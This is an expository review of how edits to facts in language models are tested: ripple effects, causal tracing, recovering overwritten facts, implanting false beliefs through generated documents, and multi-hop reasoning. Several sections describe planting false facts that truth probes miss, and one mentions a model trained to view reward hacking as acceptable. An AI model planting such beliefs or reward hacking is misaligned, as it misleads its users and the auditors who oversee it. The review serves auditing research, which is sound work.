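Early tests of editing methods covered a direct question about the edited fact, some paraphrases of it and a few unrelated facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that tests should also cover the facts that have to change with the edited one. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits by their count, although the three subsets they describe add up to 4,000. They generated about 19 to 27 test questions per edit from the public database Wikidata, using handwritten rules for 54 relations.

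The benchmark has six kinds of test. Five of them apply to the Eiffel Tower:

- Logical generalization: the tower is in Italy, because Rome is.
- Composition with a fact about the new answer: the mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome.
- Composition with a fact about another subject: the best-known tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company is in Rome.
- Aliases: "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome too.
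- Relation specificity: the tower's height stays the same.

The sixth, preservation, applies to relations with several right answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly. The table shows the percentage of these questions that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answered correctly.

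| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition, new answer | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition, other subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Aliases were much easier, with at least 86.8 percent correct in every setting. The scores for relation specificity are the most worrying for an auditor, because the model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have changed the answers.

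The wrong answers were also hard for an auditor to predict. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of them. In 45 percent it gave no real answer, such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it made a new error.

Facts about well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts but 5.5 percent for facts about popular entities, perhaps because more facts depend on those entities.

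The models did much better when the researchers left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the random facts, LLaMA's average score was 82.5 percent with this method and 48.7 percent with ROME. So LLaMA could work out many of the consequences that it missed after ROME edited its weights.

These results come from models that are now old and small, but the problem remains. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalization as the most challenging kind of ripple effect, and Moteu Ngoli and colleagues found the gaps of up to 24 percent in 2026. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal space. If that is right, an edit spreads to facts with similar representations, whether or not those facts follow from the edit.

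### Paraphrases and reverse questions

Editing methods have made more progress on paraphrases and reverse questions, though mostly in diffusion language models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, explain why ordinary language models, which process text from left to right, have trouble with them. When an ordinary model reaches the end of "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it has not yet processed the words that call for a location. Methods like ROME attach the new fact to the model's activity at that point, so the edit works for sentences that start in nearly the same way, but less reliably for paraphrases. It does little for the reverse question, which doesn't mention the tower's name.

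Diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In one such model, LLaDA-8B, Guo and colleagues found that the first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the vector for the entity. The early MLP layers then use this combined vector as the key to look up the fact, so the key differs slightly with each wording.

Their editing method, Multi-View Edit, covers many of these keys at once:

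1. It makes several versions of the statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Some hide the city, and some also hide part of the wording or add surrounding text.
2. It searches for a single value that makes the model fill in "Rome" in all of these versions.
3. It does the same in reverse, with versions that show "Rome" and hide the tower's name.
4. It writes both values into the early MLP layers.

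Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in Dream-7B, while published editing methods for ordinary models gained less than three percentage points. The third step stores the reverse link as a separate entry, so a right answer to the reverse question is not evidence of a shared structure. The method did worse on natural questions with free-form answers, where 32.5 percent of previously wrong answers in one model and 44.6 percent in the other became at least partly right.

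### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, which involves scrambling names and restoring activity. This choice assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned.

For each fact and layer, they calculated how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the activity around that layer:

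$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{scrambled}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{scrambled}}}$$

In their example about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the name scrambled. If restoring one layer raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54. They then edited the same layer and measured how much the probability of the new, false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise:

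$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If editing works best where a fact is stored, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

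The 94.7 percent figure is less impressive than it seems because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to explain, and most of it probably came from that one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the layer explained much less of the variation, yet adding tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

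Their proposed explanation is that a transformer builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. In the family models, edits also worked best in layers before those where the structure was clearest. A successful edit therefore doesn't tell an auditor that the fact was stored in the edited layer, or that the old fact is gone. Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, which is a different question, and they don't conclude that the method is wrong. They studied only short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

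### Recovering the old fact

If an edit only overrides a fact, the right input might bring the fact back. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Judged by direct questions, the edits succeeded 85 to 97 percent of the time.

The researchers placed 16 adjustable vectors in front of each question, where the embeddings of 16 extra tokens would go. Without changing the model's weights, they trained these vectors on 1,000 edited facts until the edited model tended to give its original answers. They then tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. On average, the edited model's top answer matched the unedited model's answer for 80 percent of them. Vectors trained on one editing method also worked on the others, with success rates of 74 to 83 percent.

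Sixteen vectors can't hold the answers to 1,000 questions they weren't trained on, so the answers must come from the edited model, apart from any that could be guessed from the question. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might therefore output "Rome" when given the question alone and "Paris" when the vectors precede it. An auditor who used only the question would conclude that the old fact was gone. That mistake matters most when the edit was meant to remove private information.

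A version that uses ordinary text instead of the vectors recovered 49 percent of the facts on average. Finding the text requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can then paste it into a normal prompt. For either version, the auditor also needs a set of edited facts whose original answers are known.

Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't establish that the old knowledge is still intact in a particular internal representation, and their measurements support this. In models edited with MEMIT, the vectors reduced the edit's contribution to the model's activity by 64 to 87 percent. But the reduction was about as large for facts the vectors failed to recover, so it can't fully explain why the others were recovered.

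The vectors also helped unedited models, raising the share of questions answered correctly from 35.8 to 55.1 percent, averaged over the three models. Part of the recovery may therefore come from better recall in general and not from undoing the edit. The improvement also means that ordinary questions can miss much of what even an unedited model has stored.

### Facts taught through documents

An editor can also train a model on many documents that treat the new fact as common knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts of four kinds in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

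| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

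The researchers wanted to know how closely these facts behave like ones a model learns in ordinary training, which they call "belief depth". They measured it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in related tasks? After training a model to state that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
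- Robustness: does the model keep to the fact under pressure? They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text based on the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- Internal representation: does a probe for true statements classify the fact as true?

For comparison, the researchers also wrote a persuasive prompt for each fact, and used AlphaEdit to insert the same story as a series of one-sentence edits. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. With the prompt, the model used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. With the documents, the model used most of the facts and defended them, though it held the obvious falsehoods least firmly. The reasoning model Qwen3 32B gave up implanted false facts no more often when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens than when it reasoned less.

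This is fairly encouraging for an auditor when the implanted fact is plausible, because a model that states such a fact will usually act on it too. Models trained on obvious falsehoods behaved less predictably. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the facts as true whether they came from documents or from a prompt, although the model readily stopped asserting the ones from the prompt when challenged. The probe's classification therefore didn't predict whether the model would keep asserting a fact when challenged.

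Slocum and colleagues then tried to build a probe to detect implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts they had not implanted. They repeatedly fitted the probe to 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all the false facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. An auditor using such a probe could therefore miss a plausible planted falsehood. Detection also does not show that the model treats a fact as false, because the probe may respond to side effects of the training. For example, the generated training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

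Slocum and colleagues found that belief depth stayed the same or grew with model size, but they don't know whether this will hold for much more capable models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a limit of the method, although it again used Llama 3.3 70B rather than a newer model. Its roughly 56,000 training documents presented reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, as helpful to developers and compatible with good behavior. If the model had absorbed this view deeply, learning to reward hack should not have made it misbehave in other ways, but it still did. The implanted idea was partly a value judgment, a kind of belief that Slocum and colleagues had not tested.

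### When two learned facts combine

To answer a question about a consequence of a new fact, a model often has to combine that fact with another one. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, facts about invented people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

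There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243, the models did well when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance, although they knew every separate fact.

The order of the layers may be part of the reason, but it is probably not all of it. A transformer passes through its layers once, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If this were the only problem, about half of the pairs should have worked, because their facts would have been in the right order by luck. Training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, which forced the right order, didn't help either.

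Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one from its original training. After learning the favorite programming languages of invented people, it correctly answered about 20 percent of questions such as who created a given person's favorite language. It could recall about 65 percent of the facts about the languages, so it combined the two facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it could recall both.

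Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the model represents the linking entity. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce Hay as an answer. To find Hay's birthplace, it must use Hay as the starting point of a question, and the two representations of Hay may not match.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports a version of this. In small transformers trained from scratch, the lower layers formed a usable representation of the linking entity. The upper layers failed to use it if the second fact had appeared in training only by itself, because the lower layers had then already found the answer and the upper layers only had to output it. The models could combine two facts when the second had also served as a second step in other training examples, even if the first had never been part of a combination. This would explain why Llama could combine a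 new fact about a person with an old one about a programming language, since its training text had probably used the old fact in many ways. Passing the activity through the same layers twice also let the small models combine facts that had appeared only separately in training.

If the explanation carries over to edits, an auditor could predict which consequences of an edit will fail. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should sometimes name the tower's new country correctly, because the second step uses a familiar fact (Rome is in Italy). It should usually give the wrong location for the best-known tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company, because the second step uses the edited fact. RippleEdits includes both kinds of question, but the editing method ROME scored about 38 percent on each. This doesn't refute the explanation, because ROME writes facts into a model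 differently from ordinary training, but auditors can't yet rely on the prediction.

Newer models are much better at combining facts they learned in ordinary training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Answering without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions right, while the older GPT-4 got 9.7 and 3.9 percent. Gemini's figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. Gemini's two-step score of 60 percent also depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model room for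 more computation. Without them, it scored 46 percent.

*ImplicitHop* reports a similar range for two-step questions, 37 to 64 percent. It also suggests that edits work better when made in the prompt. On chains of six facts, the models answered correctly 2 to 6 percent of the time from memory alone, but 36 to 71 percent of the time when the prompt also stated the facts under their real names.

Neither study taught the models anything new, so neither shows whether a 2026 model could combine two facts it learned separately through fine-tuning. An auditor who checks two implanted facts one at a time therefore still can't assume that the model will combine them to draw a conclusion, though it is much more likely to do so if it reasons in writing.

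### What should follow from an edit?

All these tests work only if somebody knows the right answers after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, object that the right answers are often undefined. For example, if a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the tower must be in Italy, but it's unclear whether workers moved it there or it was always there. If they moved it, Gustave Eiffel's company still built it for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If it was always in Rome, the company probably didn't.

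"Fundamental Problems with Model Editing" describes twelve problems with editing facts in language models. One is that a new fact may not settle which other beliefs should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. An edit also usually comes without a source or an explanation, which a person would use to decide how to interpret it. Even when it's clear which belief should change, it can be hard to say by how much. For example, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but the size of that change is unclear.

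A low score for ripple effects can therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the model's inferences and the benchmark's rules. For example, one rule in RippleEdits assumes that siblings have the same mother, which is wrong for some half-siblings. But such mismatches can't explain all the failures. Edited models also did badly on tests of relation specificity, which check that unrelated facts about the subject stay the same. The tower's height is such a fact, and it shouldn't change under any reasonable interpretation of the edit.

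Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the correct result of an edit can be calculated. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts, with some noise, and trained a transformer on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gives the ideal probability of every related fact after an edit. Suppose 90 percent of the people born in Italy in the data are Italian citizens. If an edit moves a woman's birthplace to Italy and the data contains nothing else about her citizenship, the Bayesian model would assign a probability of about 0.9 to her being an Italian citizen. A language model that assigns 0.3 is wrong. After edits, the transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones, so edits generalize poorly even when the right answer is well defined.

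The setting solves the problem by excluding the real world. The ideal probabilities are correct only for that dataset, so an auditor can't use them to determine what a pretrained model should conclude from everything else it has learned.

Before generating documents about each false fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing the fact's background and some of its consequences. For the inverse cube law, such a description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length, but no description can cover every consequence. The researchers used another model to judge whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the fact, and they excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how models answer questions that the description left open.

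Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to edit, because it may express different beliefs in different contexts. The model that used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in a critique is an example. A better description of the false world would not remove that inconsistency.

Before the edit, an auditor can still make the test fairer by sorting the questions into three groups: those whose answers must change, those whose answers must stay the same, and those the edit leaves open. Only the first two groups can show whether the model is consistent. For the Eiffel Tower, questions about its country belong in the first group, questions about its height in the second, and questions about the World's Fair in the third.
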